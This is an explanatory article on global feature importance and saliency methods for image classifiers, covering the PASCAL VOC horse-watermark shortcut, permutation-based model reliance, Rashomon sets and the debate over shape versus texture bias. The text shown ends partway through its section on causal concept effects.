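# Global feature importance for image classifiers, and whether attributions show what a model relies on

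## What it means for an image classifier to rely on a feature

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "car". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn a rule for doing this from labelled photographs, and nobody writes the rule down. Feature importance methods try to recover part of the rule by scoring how much the properties of an image matter to the classifier. A global importance measure gives each property one score for a whole dataset, for example how much a model depends on watermarks across ten thousand photographs. A saliency map is a heat map over a single picture, marking the pixels that supposedly mattered for that picture's class. Saliency maps are easy to look at, and people often treat them as evidence of what a model depends on in general, but researchers disagree about how well they support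 such conclusions.

### The horse photographs

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a benchmark of 9,963 photographs collected automatically from Flickr. About one fifth of its horse pictures have a source tag, a small line of text in a corner. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes two classifiers trained on this benchmark that both recognise its horses well. One is a deep neural network, and its heat map for a horse picture highlights the horse and rider. The other uses Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Its heat map highlights the source tag, and cutting the tag out of the picture greatly lowers its score for "horse".

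According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the challenge had overlooked the tags for many years. Good test results gave them no reason to look, since a model that relies on the tags does well on any test set whose horse photos also have them. It would do badly on horse photos without tags. A feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but not where people want to use the model, is a shortcut. Models that depend on shortcuts are also called "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

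ImageNet, a much larger dataset, has a similar flaw. Some photographs in its "carton" class have Chinese characters printed across the middle, and *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes how the standard network VGG16 uses them to predict "carton". Other marks in these photographs, such as web addresses and timestamps, are near the edge, which standard preprocessing crops out. The network is therefore unlikely to have learned anything from them, however strongly they correlate with the label.

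Somebody who wants to use one of these models knows that the watermark is in the data, but wants to know whether that model's success depends on it.

### Pixels, scores and concepts

A classifier takes in a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, comes to 150,528 numbers. The classifier puts out one score per class. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which introduced one of the first kinds of saliency map for deep networks, used a network with 1,000 classes. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The probability of "horse" can therefore go up just because the score for "dog" went down. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw scores for this reason, and most of the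 methods below also use them. In the formulas, S is the raw score of the class in question.

Pixels are a poor unit for explanations, even though they are a natural one for computers. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, note that a word usually means something by itself, whereas a pixel conveys little without the pixels around it. What a pixel shows also varies across a dataset. The pixel in row 40, column 112 may show a mane in one photograph and sky in another, so a single importance score for it would have no clear meaning. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this with ships. The classifier recognises one ship by its wheelhouse, another by its sails and a third by its bow, and the average of all the heat maps highlights only the centre of the image.

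A concept is a feature that a person can name, like "watermark", "chair", "texture" or "patient over 60". It can sit on different pixels in every image, or on no particular pixels, like a patient's age in an X-ray. A person can mark which images in a dataset contain the concept, and then ask how much a model depends on it. The horse question makes sense only when features are concepts, but somebody has to choose and label them, and the network's own computation may not divide into the same concepts.

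### Three meanings of "important"

When people call a feature important to a classifier, they may mean any of three different properties.

- **Sensitivity** is how much the model's output changes when the feature changes.
- **Reliance** is how much the model's performance falls when the feature becomes uninformative.
- **Informativeness** is the statistical association between the feature and the correct label, whatever the model does.

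The word "reliance" comes from *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, where Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) chose it over "importance" because statisticians had used "importance" for more than one purpose. They define a model's reliance on a feature as its average error, or loss, when the feature's values are scrambled across examples, divided by its ordinary loss. Scrambling keeps the feature's usual spread of values but breaks the link between each value and its example. A ratio of 2 means the loss doubles, and a ratio of 1 means no reliance. The standard way to estimate the ratio is permutation importance, which shuffles the feature's values among the examples.

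A toy horse detector shows how the three come apart. It computes

score = c × (p − b)

and reports a horse whenever the score is positive. Here p is the brightness of the patch where a horse would stand. A horse adds 1 to it, the absence of a horse subtracts 1, and the lighting of the day adds or subtracts 2 at random. The brightness of the background, b, consists of the lighting alone. The contrast c is 1 or 2, also at random. Some of the horse photographs, and no others, have a watermark, which the formula leaves out. Subtracting b cancels the lighting exactly, so the detector is always right.

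The detector is sensitive to contrast but does not rely on it. Doubling c doubles the score, but shuffling c among the photographs changes none of the detector's decisions. The detector does rely on background brightness, although this feature is uninformative because it is the same on average with or without a horse. If background brightness is shuffled, the lighting no longer cancels and accuracy drops from 100 to about 75 percent. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. The watermark is informative, but the detector neither responds to it nor relies on it.

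A model cannot rely on a feature without being sensitive to it somewhere, because if its output never changes when the feature changes, scrambling the feature cannot hurt its performance. However, a model that relies on a feature may still show no response to a very small change in that feature in a particular image.

### Local and global, faithful and plausible

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the usual definitions, in which a local explanation concerns an individual prediction and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour across the entire dataset. Saliency maps are local, whereas reliance is global by definition, since measuring performance requires many labelled examples.

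The words "local" and "global" have a second use in technical papers. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call a method "local" if it describes the effect of infinitesimal changes to the input, and "global" if it describes a feature's effect relative to a baseline, the value that replaces a removed feature, such as black or grey. Both kinds of method explain a single image. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) follows this usage and warns that it differs from the other usage.

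An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the model uses, and plausible if it agrees with what a person expects or finds convincing. The Fisher vector classifier relies on the text in the corner of the image, so a heat map highlighting that text is faithful even though it looks like a malfunction, while one highlighting the horse would be plausible but unfaithful. Ancona and colleagues warn that people who judge attribution methods by eye favour the ones that match their expectations and may penalise the ones that better reflect the network. They add that when a map looks odd, it is hard to tell whether the fault lies with the model or the attribution method.

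### How the saliency methods compute their scores

The common methods all produce an attribution, which scores each part of one input by its share in the output. They differ in how they define "share".

The plain **gradient** is among the oldest of them for deep networks. Simonyan and colleagues treat the network as roughly linear near the given picture and ask how steeply the score rises or falls as each pixel changes:

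score of pixel i = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

For a colour picture, the map uses the largest of the three values at each pixel. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map. The map measures sensitivity, so a high value means that a tiny change to that pixel would change the class score a lot.

The gradient also measures sensitivity only to very small changes in the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 without the feature. Similarly, if a network already classifies an image as a horse with a probability near 1, fading the watermark slightly may not change the output even though removing it would have a large effect.

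**Gradient times input** multiplies the signed gradient by the pixel's value, xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ. Ancona and colleagues explain the purpose with two investments. After ten years, each dollar in the first returns 1.05 dollars and each dollar in the second returns 10. An investor can use these gradients, 1.05 and 10, to decide where to put the next dollar. But if the investor had put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first produced 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second 10,000. Multiplying the gradients by the inputs gives these contributions, which reverse the ranking. In a linear model, the product is exactly the change in output from setting the feature to zero. In a neural network, it approximates that change, so the method still measures a kind of sensitivity, in this case to removing the feature. A pixel with value zero always scores zero, however the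 model uses it.

**Integrated Gradients**, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced, deals with the flat regions by collecting gradients along the way. It starts from a baseline picture x′, often all black, and moves in a straight line to the real picture x:

score of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂S/∂xᵢ along the line)

In practice, a program takes the average over about 20 to 300 steps. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the picture and its output on the baseline, a property called completeness. The scores also depend on the choice of baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this with a model that multiplies two features, S = x₁ × x₂, when both equal 1. With the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets ½. With the baseline (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both answers are correct, because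 each compares the picture with a different starting point. The method measures sensitivity over the whole distance from the baseline to the picture.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation**, or LRP, begins with the output score and hands it back through the network, layer by layer. Each unit divides the relevance it has received among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

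Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the next layer, and R is relevance. The final pixel scores sum to the output. Lapuschkin and colleagues, who made their horse heat maps this way, stress that LRP explains the output rather than its local variation. This makes LRP hard to place among the three notions, since it doesn't involve changing anything. It is still closest to sensitivity. Ancona and colleagues prove that a common version of LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, which leave positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero.

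**Grad-CAM** works on the network's internal feature maps instead of the pixels. A convolutional network, the type most often used for images, produces a stack of coarse grids in its last convolutional layer, and each grid records where some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of a grid, averages these into one weight aₖ for that grid Aₖ, and adds up the weighted grids:

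map = ReLU(Σₖ aₖ × Aₖ)

The ReLU discards the places that count against the class. Grad-CAM then enlarges the result to the size of the picture, which is why its maps look like soft blobs. The maps show how sensitive the score is to internal patterns in the places where those patterns are present, and their values do not add up to the output.

**Occlusion** measures how far a classifier's score falls as a grey patch is moved to each position in the image. It needs no gradients. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced the method for convolutional networks.

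score of patch = S(picture) − S(picture with the patch covered)

Occlusion directly measures sensitivity to removal. The map changes with the size and colour of the patch, and it can miss redundant features. If a photograph has two watermarks and either is enough for the model's prediction, covering just one changes nothing, so both score zero.

**LIME** divides the image into segments, makes many copies with random sets of segments greyed out, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the classifier's score from which segments remained visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each segment's coefficient is its attribution, which measures how much the score changes on average when that segment is greyed out. This average depends on how LIME draws and weights the copies.

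**SHAP** is based on the Shapley value, a 1953 rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game. It adds features to the image one at a time and scores each by how much the output changes when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. For the product of two features above, adding the second feature raises the output from 0 to 1, so each feature scores ½, while occlusion with zeros would give each a score of 1. An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of features, over a million subsets for 20 segments, so programs estimate the scores from a sample. One popular version, KernelSHAP, is LIME's regression with a particular choice of weights.

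SHAP also needs a rule for estimating the model's output when some features are absent, and Sarpong and Commey regard this as often its most consequential choice. One rule fills in the absent features with values from other images, regardless of what is visible, so SHAP again measures sensitivity to removal. Another fills them in with values that usually accompany the visible features, which moves SHAP closer to measuring informativeness. For example, if watermarks occur only on horse photographs, seeing a watermark raises the expected horse score even for a model that ignores watermarks, and SHAP can attribute that increase to the watermark.

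Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LRP and occlusion give identical scores on a linear model when the baseline is zero. The methods differ on neural networks because these are not linear, and a single number per pixel cannot show how features act together.

None of the eight calculations uses the correct label, so if a photograph of a car contains a tag and the model classifies the car as a horse, the tag can get a high score for causing the error. Covert and colleagues class occlusion, LIME and SHAP as methods that explain an individual prediction, and permutation tests as methods that explain the loss over a dataset. Inferring from a heat map that the model relies on a high-scoring region therefore means generalising from one picture to all of them, and from the output to whether the output is correct. It also means assuming that a grey patch or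 a black baseline is a fair stand-in for the feature's absence.

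## Measuring reliance by scrambling one feature across a dataset

Permutation importance comes from Leo Breiman's 2001 paper on random forests, which are sets of decision trees that vote on the answer. Each tree learns from a random part of the training data, so the remaining examples can be used to test it. According to Seldon's *PermutationImportance*, the manual for a software library, Breiman built a tree, shuffled the values of one feature among its remaining examples, ran the tree on them and saved its predictions. The feature's importance was the percentage by which shuffling raised the error rate.

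Nothing in this procedure requires trees. Fisher and colleagues adapted it to any model, and the result is the ratio they call reliance:

1. Run the model on a labelled dataset and compute its average loss.
2. Give each example the feature's value from some other example, leaving its label and its other features alone.
3. Run the same model again, without retraining it, and compute the new average loss.
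4. Divide the new loss by the original one.

In symbols, let x be the feature, z everything else about an example, y its label, f the model and L the loss. If a and b are two examples drawn independently from the data, then

model reliance = E[L(f(xₐ, z_b), y_b)] / E[L(f(x_b, z_b), y_b)]

where E is the average over all such draws. In the numerator, only the feature's value comes from a different example.

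Breiman used a single random shuffle, whereas Fisher and colleagues average over every pair of different examples. An ordinary shuffle leaves some examples with their own values. For instance, Seldon points out that rearranging four examples into the order 1, 2, 4, 3 scrambles only two of them, which makes the loss look too low. However, 10,000 photographs form almost 100 million ordered pairs, so Fisher and colleagues also offer an estimate that takes less computation, which swaps the feature's values between two halves of the dataset. For random shuffles, *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package, recommends repeating the shuffle and averaging the results.

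### The couch and the television

Suppose 50 of 100 photographs show homes. A couch appears in 45 of the homes and in 5 of the other photographs. A model outputs "home" exactly when a photograph contains a couch. It misclassifies the 5 homes without couches and the 5 other photographs with couches, so its error is 10 percent.

Shuffling the couches among the pictures still leaves a couch in half of them, but the couches no longer have anything to do with homes. The model's error therefore rises from 10 percent to about 50 percent, and its reliance on couches is 50 / 10 = 5.

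A television appears in exactly the same pictures as the couch, but the model does not use it. Shuffling the televisions changes no predictions, so the error stays at 10 percent and the reliance is 1. Because the television and the couch are equally informative about homes, no statistic computed from the labels and features alone could show which one the model uses.

A reliance below 1 means the model does better when the feature is scrambled. A model that outputs "home" exactly when there is no couch would be wrong on 90 of the 100 pictures. Shuffling the couches would reduce its error to about 50 percent, so its reliance would be about 0.55. Fisher and colleagues note that such models are typically suboptimal, and that a model that does not rely on the feature would often do at least as well.

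A model can have a reliance of 1 on a feature and still use it. If we test the original couch model on 100 new photographs, with couches in 25 of the 50 homes and 25 of the 50 other pictures, its error is 50 percent before the shuffle and about 50 percent after it. Its reliance is therefore about 1, although its output still depends only on couches. Reliance thus depends on both the model and the dataset. Some definitions avoid this problem by leaving out the labels. *LUCID* (2026) defines permutation importance as the average discrepancy between the predictions before and after the feature is replaced. By that definition, the couch is equally important in the original and new photographs, because about half of the predictions change in each set. However, this definition only measures how sensitive the predictions are to the couch, and doesn't show whether the couch helps the model classify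 photographs correctly.

Many researchers subtract the original loss instead of dividing by it. The couch then has an importance of 40 percentage points and the television 0. Fisher and colleagues prefer the ratio because it can be compared across problems whose outcomes have different scales, but they acknowledge that the difference is more stable when the original loss is small. This matters for image classifiers, which often make few errors. If a model's error rises from 1 to 5 percent, the ratio is also 5, though accuracy falls by only 4 points. The toy horse detector described earlier makes no errors, so computing the ratio for background brightness would require dividing by zero, while the difference is 25 points.

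### Two measures that give the couch no importance

Shuffling couches produces pictures with a couch and no television, which the original photographs never contain. Conditional permutation, which Strobl and colleagues proposed for random forests in 2008, avoids this by exchanging a feature's values only between examples that agree on the other features. In the example, it exchanges couches only between pictures that both have a television or both lack one. Couches and televisions always appear together in the original photographs, so the exchange changes nothing. The error stays at 10 percent, and the conditional reliance is 1.

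Another approach is to delete the couch from the data and train a new model. The new model can also reach an error of 10 percent by using the television instead, so this measure gives the couch no importance either. Yet the couch is the only thing the original model uses. The three measures give different results because they measure different things.

| Measure | Error afterwards | Score for the couch | Question |
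|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | about 50% | 5 | How much does this model's accuracy depend on couches? |
| Conditional permutation | 10% | 1 | How much does it depend on information that only couches provide? |
| Retraining without couches | 10% | 1 | How much worse would a new model be without couches? |

Fisher and colleagues call the score from retraining "algorithm reliance". It compares two models, so it does not measure how much either relies on the feature. It is useful for deciding what data to collect. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who wants to know whether a biomarker is worth measuring when others are available. Somebody who already has a classifier and worries that it will fail in homes without couches needs the permutation score.

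Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, found a similar disagreement in real data when they trained random forests to predict hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high under Breiman's measure but quite low when they shuffled it and then trained a new forest. A likely reason is that other features, such as the season, carry much of the same information.

Conditional permutation has an advantage for scientists who use a model to learn about the world. Ewald and colleagues prove that a nonzero score, when computed as a difference, means the feature carries information about the label that the other features lack. Ordinary permutation does not guarantee this. In one of their simulations, two features were nearly identical and had nothing to do with the outcome, but the fitted linear model contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, which almost cancels out on unshuffled data.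 Shuffling either feature breaks the cancellation, so both looked important. The scores correctly describe what the model's accuracy depends on, but they would mislead anyone who took them as facts about the outcome.

When two features carry the same information, it helps to test them together. If someone shuffles couches and televisions as a pair, the couch model's error rises to about 50 percent. A new model trained without either feature, and with no other informative features, can also only guess. Hooker and Mentch consider joint tests followed by retraining the most reliable way they know to detect such redundancy, but it is hard to know which features to group.

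### Equally accurate models can rely on different features

Other models can classify these photographs as accurately as the couch model. A model that outputs "home" exactly when there is a television also has an error of 10 percent, but its reliance is 1 on the couch and 5 on the television. A model that requires both objects has the same error and a reliance of 3 on each. A developer cannot tell these models apart by test accuracy, and random details of training may determine which one the developer gets.

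Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 Kurosawa film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. Fisher and colleagues define a Rashomon set as all the models of a chosen type whose loss is at most a small amount ε above a reference model's. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature within this set. Among models that use only the couch and the television and match the error of 10 percent, reliance on the couch ranges from 1 to 5. A low maximum means that no good model of that type relies much on the feature, while a high minimum means that all of them rely on it heavily.

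Fisher and colleagues used the range to study COMPAS, a proprietary tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They could not inspect the tool, so they fitted models to predict its scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Their reference model had a reliance of 1.09 on race and sex together, and 2.78 on age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony. Among all models of the same type with nearly as low a loss, reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, and reliance on the other group from 1.77 to 3.61. They concluded that race and sex play at most a modest role in COMPAS scores. This inference assumes that at least one of these models relies on each group of features as much as COMPAS does, either directly or through related information.

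The ends of a range also do not show how reliance on one feature trades off against reliance on another. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) therefore records each good model's reliance on all features at once. For the photographs, this would show that the models that rely most on couches ignore televisions.

Nobody can yet compute the full range for neural networks. Fisher and colleagues could compute it for linear models and some kernel models, but called it an open problem for networks because there is no general way to find the network with the lowest loss. Later work extended the exact calculations to tree-based models. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) cites an analytical solution for random forests, and *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) calculates the range from a complete collection of good small trees.

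With networks, researchers instead collect a sample of good models. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists several ways to do this, including training with different random seeds, altering the activations inside a trained network and perturbing its final layer. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) introduced what it describes as the first method to approximate a Rashomon set for computer vision. The method applies to networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with learned examples. For ordinary medical image classifiers, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports training 1,500 networks, 50 for each combination of dataset and architecture. Within each combination, the networks differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer.

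These samples can only understate the range, because they may miss a model that relies on the feature much more or much less. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 image classifiers on two standard benchmarks, varying the starting weights, the order of the training data and which units were randomly switched off during training. They conclude that models with similar accuracy may rely on different features, based on differences in the models' attribution maps from gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LRP. But they did not scramble features and measure the loss, and they warn that the maps do not support causal claims about the networks' internal mechanisms. The study is good evidence that explanations vary between equally accurate networks, but weaker evidence that the networks rely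 on different features.

### The objection from impossible combinations

Hooker and Mentch argue against permuting features that depend on one another. If a medical dataset records sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy creates records of pregnant men. The training data contains no such patients, so the model's predictions for them are extrapolations, and the importance score depends partly on how the model extrapolates.

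Hooker and Mentch tested this with simulated data for which they knew the correct ranking. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, and the first five had equal weights. When all features were independent, random forests, small neural networks and linear models all ranked them correctly. Then they gave the first two features a correlation of 0.9. The forests and networks now ranked these two above the other three with the same weight, and often above a feature with a larger weight. The linear models still ranked everything correctly.

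A simpler simulation shows why. The outcome depends only on x₁, but x₂ is strongly correlated with x₁, so the data lie near a diagonal line. Shuffling x₂ scatters the points over the whole square, including corners with almost no training data. A decision tree predicts by averaging nearby training examples. In an empty corner, those examples may come from either end of the diagonal, so the forest's prediction changes with x₂ even though the true outcome does not. Neural networks trained on similar data, by contrast, make very different predictions from one another in these corners.

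The damage can be large, but it depends on the model. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted several models to a classic dataset of Boston house prices. In a linear regression with interaction terms, ordinary permutation gave a zoning variable an importance of about 220, the highest of any feature. When they restricted the shuffling to plausible combinations of feature values, its importance fell to about 0.72. The scores of a random forest changed much less.

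*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) gives the main reply to the objection. Someone who wants to explain a model should break the correlations, because then only features that the model uses can get credit. The paper argues this for Shapley values, which can credit a feature the model ignores, as with the watermark earlier, if they follow the correlations in the data. Conditional permutation does not make that mistake, since changing an ignored feature never affects the loss, but it gives no credit to a couch that the model does use. The paper also tested both kinds of Shapley value on a loan model by taking the features each kind ranked highest and setting them to their average values. The kind that breaks correlations found features with a larger effect on the predictions. However, setting features to their averages also ignores correlations, so the test was biased towards that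 kind.

The reply is strongest when a combination is missing from the data but not impossible. Some horse photographs have no source tag, and some homes have a couch but no television. A shortcut is dangerous because the features it links will sometimes appear separately when people use the model, and the model's owner wants to know if it behaves erratically on such inputs. The reply is weaker for pregnant men, because predictions about them can't be used to judge how the model will perform on real patients. Permutation importance combines the results for both kinds of input into one number.

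Fisher and colleagues note that conditional reliance, which shuffles a feature only among examples that agree on all other features, avoids impossible combinations in principle, but that such examples may be rare. They therefore suggest predicting the feature from the others, shuffling only the prediction errors, and adding these back. Borgonovo and colleagues show that even this can create values outside the range of the data. They propose using ranks to convert each feature to a bell-shaped scale, shuffling the errors on that scale, and converting back. The new points then stay within each feature's observed range, and they follow the original joint distribution if the dependence between the features has a form called a Gaussian copula. There is no reason to expect the pixels of photographs to have that form.

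### Why pixels cannot simply be shuffled between photographs

In the couch example, "couch" could be a column in a table, with a 1 for each picture that contains a couch. Shuffling that column is easy, but a neural network takes in pixels, and swapping the labels "couch" and "no couch" between two photographs doesn't change their pixels.

Shuffling individual pixels does not solve the problem. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixel positions, and shuffling the values at one position across the photographs changes at most one pixel in each. The network can usually still recognise the couch from the surrounding pixels, so nearly every position would probably score close to 1, even if the network relied entirely on couches. This is the same redundancy as with the couch and the television, but spread over thousands of features.

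Exchanging larger patches would affect the output more, but the position of a couch varies between photographs. A patch from a beach scene pasted into a living room might cover half the couch, part of a lamp and some wall, and would add unnatural sharp edges. If the error rose, nobody could tell whether the missing couch, the missing lamp or the edges had caused it. Conditional shuffling would require photographs that match everywhere outside the patch, and almost no ordinary photographs do.

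Scrambling the presence of couches across a dataset requires adding a couch to some photographs and removing it from others. The rest of each scene must stay plausible and unchanged, so methods such as DEPICT use image generators.

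## Changing concepts in images: suppression, editing and generation

Some concepts, unlike objects such as a couch, extend over the whole image, and an ordinary filter can remove them. Blurring removes fine texture, and converting to greyscale removes colour. Researchers can apply the same filter to every image in a labelled dataset and measure how much a model's accuracy falls. Like permutation importance, this measures how much the model relies on a concept, but it removes the concept instead of shuffling it among the images.

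### Filtering out shape, texture or colour

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) used filters to find out whether image classifiers rely on shape, texture or colour. They define shape as contours and the arrangement of parts, texture as repeated patterns and fine surface detail, and colour as hue, wherever it appears. They chose two transformations for each property.

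| Property | Transformation | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Patch shuffle | Cuts it into a grid of squares and rearranges them |
| Shape | Patch rotation | Leaves the squares in place but turns them |
| Texture | Bilateral filter | Smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges |
| Texture | Gaussian blur | Smooths everything, including edges |
| Colour | Greyscale | Removes colour |
| Colour | Channel shuffle | Swaps the red, green and blue values |

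The effect of patch shuffle depends on the size of the squares. A 3 by 3 grid of large squares breaks up the outline of a car but may leave a wheel intact, so it mainly removes global shape. A 6 by 6 grid breaks up the wheel too, which removes local shape.

No filter removes exactly one property, so Burgert and colleagues measured how each filter changed texture and shape in 800 ImageNet photographs. For texture, they measured how much brightness varies within small neighbourhoods and how much fine detail the image has. For shape, they compared the edges and brightness gradients with those of the original. On a scale where the original scores 1, the bilateral filter left texture at 0.52 and shape at 0.80. Gaussian blur removed more of both, leaving texture at 0.35 and shape at 0.66. Patch shuffle with a 6 by 6 grid left texture at 1.00 and shape at 0.18.

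They then tested 20 people and 12 networks on photographs from 16 everyday categories. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The networks included ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, and CLIP, which was trained to match images with text. The table shows the share of original accuracy that some of them kept under patch shuffle, the bilateral filter and greyscale.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
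|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy without texture but only 28 percent without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. With modern training, the same architecture kept 62 percent without local shape, so the reliance on local shape also depends on training.

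The effect of removing a feature also depends on the subject of the images. For ResNet50 models trained from scratch on medical datasets, removing colour greatly reduced performance on most of the datasets. Removing texture reduced performance much more on aerial and satellite photographs than on everyday photographs.

### The older claim of texture bias

That paper's title reverses the title of a well-known earlier paper, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, which repaints one image with the textures of another, to make 1,280 pictures whose shape and texture belong to different classes, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks then classified the pictures.

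Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 96 percent of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22 percent of ResNet50's. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet50 on photographs that they had repainted in the style of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. This raised the model's share of shape answers to 81 percent.

This cue-conflict test can correctly show that a network favours texture over shape, while the filters correctly show that its accuracy on ordinary photographs does not depend on texture. Suppose a network gives three points to the class whose texture it recognises and two points to the class whose shape it recognises. It will classify every cat with elephant skin as an elephant. But if a filter removes the texture from ordinary photographs, the correct class still gets two points for its shape and no other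 class gets any, so accuracy does not fall.

The cue-conflict test therefore measures which cue influences the output more when the two disagree, which is a form of sensitivity. *The Shape of Events* (2026) applies this test and patch shuffling to the same networks and treats the two as complementary. It describes its result as a shift in preference towards shape rather than a strict fall in reliance on texture.

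The test also may not measure preference well. Burgert and colleagues point out that style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the picture contains more of the texture class than of the shape class. The "texture" also includes colour and pieces of outline. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) also object, in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, that shape bias is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8 percent of the shapes and 2 percent of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 percent. Such low rates are realistic. When convolutional networks could choose from all their labels, their first answer matched the shape in 4 percent of the pictures and the texture in 21 percent. With the test's short list of labels, the figures were 20 and 30 percent,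 so the answer matched neither in about half of the pictures. The reported bias leaves those pictures out.

Kim and colleagues replaced the hybrid pictures with 6,000 new ones that show either a shape or a texture alone. A ResNet50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on the new pictures, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the old ones. The result depends partly on the choice of classes, which the researchers picked for their distinctive shape, like an hourglass, or distinctive texture, like a strawberry.

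### When one filter does more damage than another

The two filters do not seem equally severe, since people kept 98 percent of their accuracy without texture but only 76 percent when patch shuffle removed local shape. Comparing 80 percent with 28 percent ignores this difference. But the standard ResNet50 lost far more accuracy than people did under patch shuffle, so severity alone does not explain its drop.

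Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the filters on a common scale. They describe each image by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculate how well these separate the 16 categories:

J = (scatter between categories) / (scatter within categories)

The damage done by a filter is the share of this separation that it destroys:

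damage = 1 − J(filtered images) / J(original images)

Jiang and colleagues then varied the strength of a Gaussian blur, which removes texture, and of a grid distortion, which bends the image to disrupt shape. When the two did equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy under the blur. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

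Besides equalising the damage, however, Jiang and colleagues replaced patch shuffle with grid distortion, which is smoother and creates no artificial edges between squares. In a pilot test at fixed settings, before they equalised the damage, four of the five networks did worse under the blur than under the distortion. Their ResNet50 kept 64 percent of its accuracy under the blur and 72 percent under the distortion. The choice of filters may therefore account for much of the reversal. The blur also weakened shapes, reducing the match between brightness gradients to 0.57, so some of the drop in accuracy may have come from the loss of shape.

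Whether convolutional networks rely more on shape or on texture thus remains unsettled, and the answer may always depend on how researchers remove each property. Comparing models under the same filter is safer, because every model receives the same damaged images. For example, modern training raises ResNet50's score on images without local shape from 28 to 62 percent, and this comparison does not require deciding how much shape removal is equivalent to a given amount of texture removal. The gain could still partly reflect practice with similar images, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge, because some training methods cut up or mask photographs.

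### The causal effect of a concept

Filters cannot remove a couch or a pair of glasses. For concepts like these, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define importance by comparing two versions of the same world. If C is a concept that an image I either contains or lacks, and f(I) is the classifier's output, then

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

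The operator "do" comes from causal inference and means setting the concept to a value without changing the image's other causes. The first term is the average output when every image has the concept, and the second is the average when none does.

Without the "do", the formula would compare photographs that happen to contain the concept with those that don't. Suppose cars and bicycles often appear together in street photographs, and a classifier detects bicycles without using cars as evidence. Its average bicycle score will still be higher for photographs with cars, because more of them contain bicycles. Editing the cars out doesn't change the scores, so the CaCE of cars is zero.

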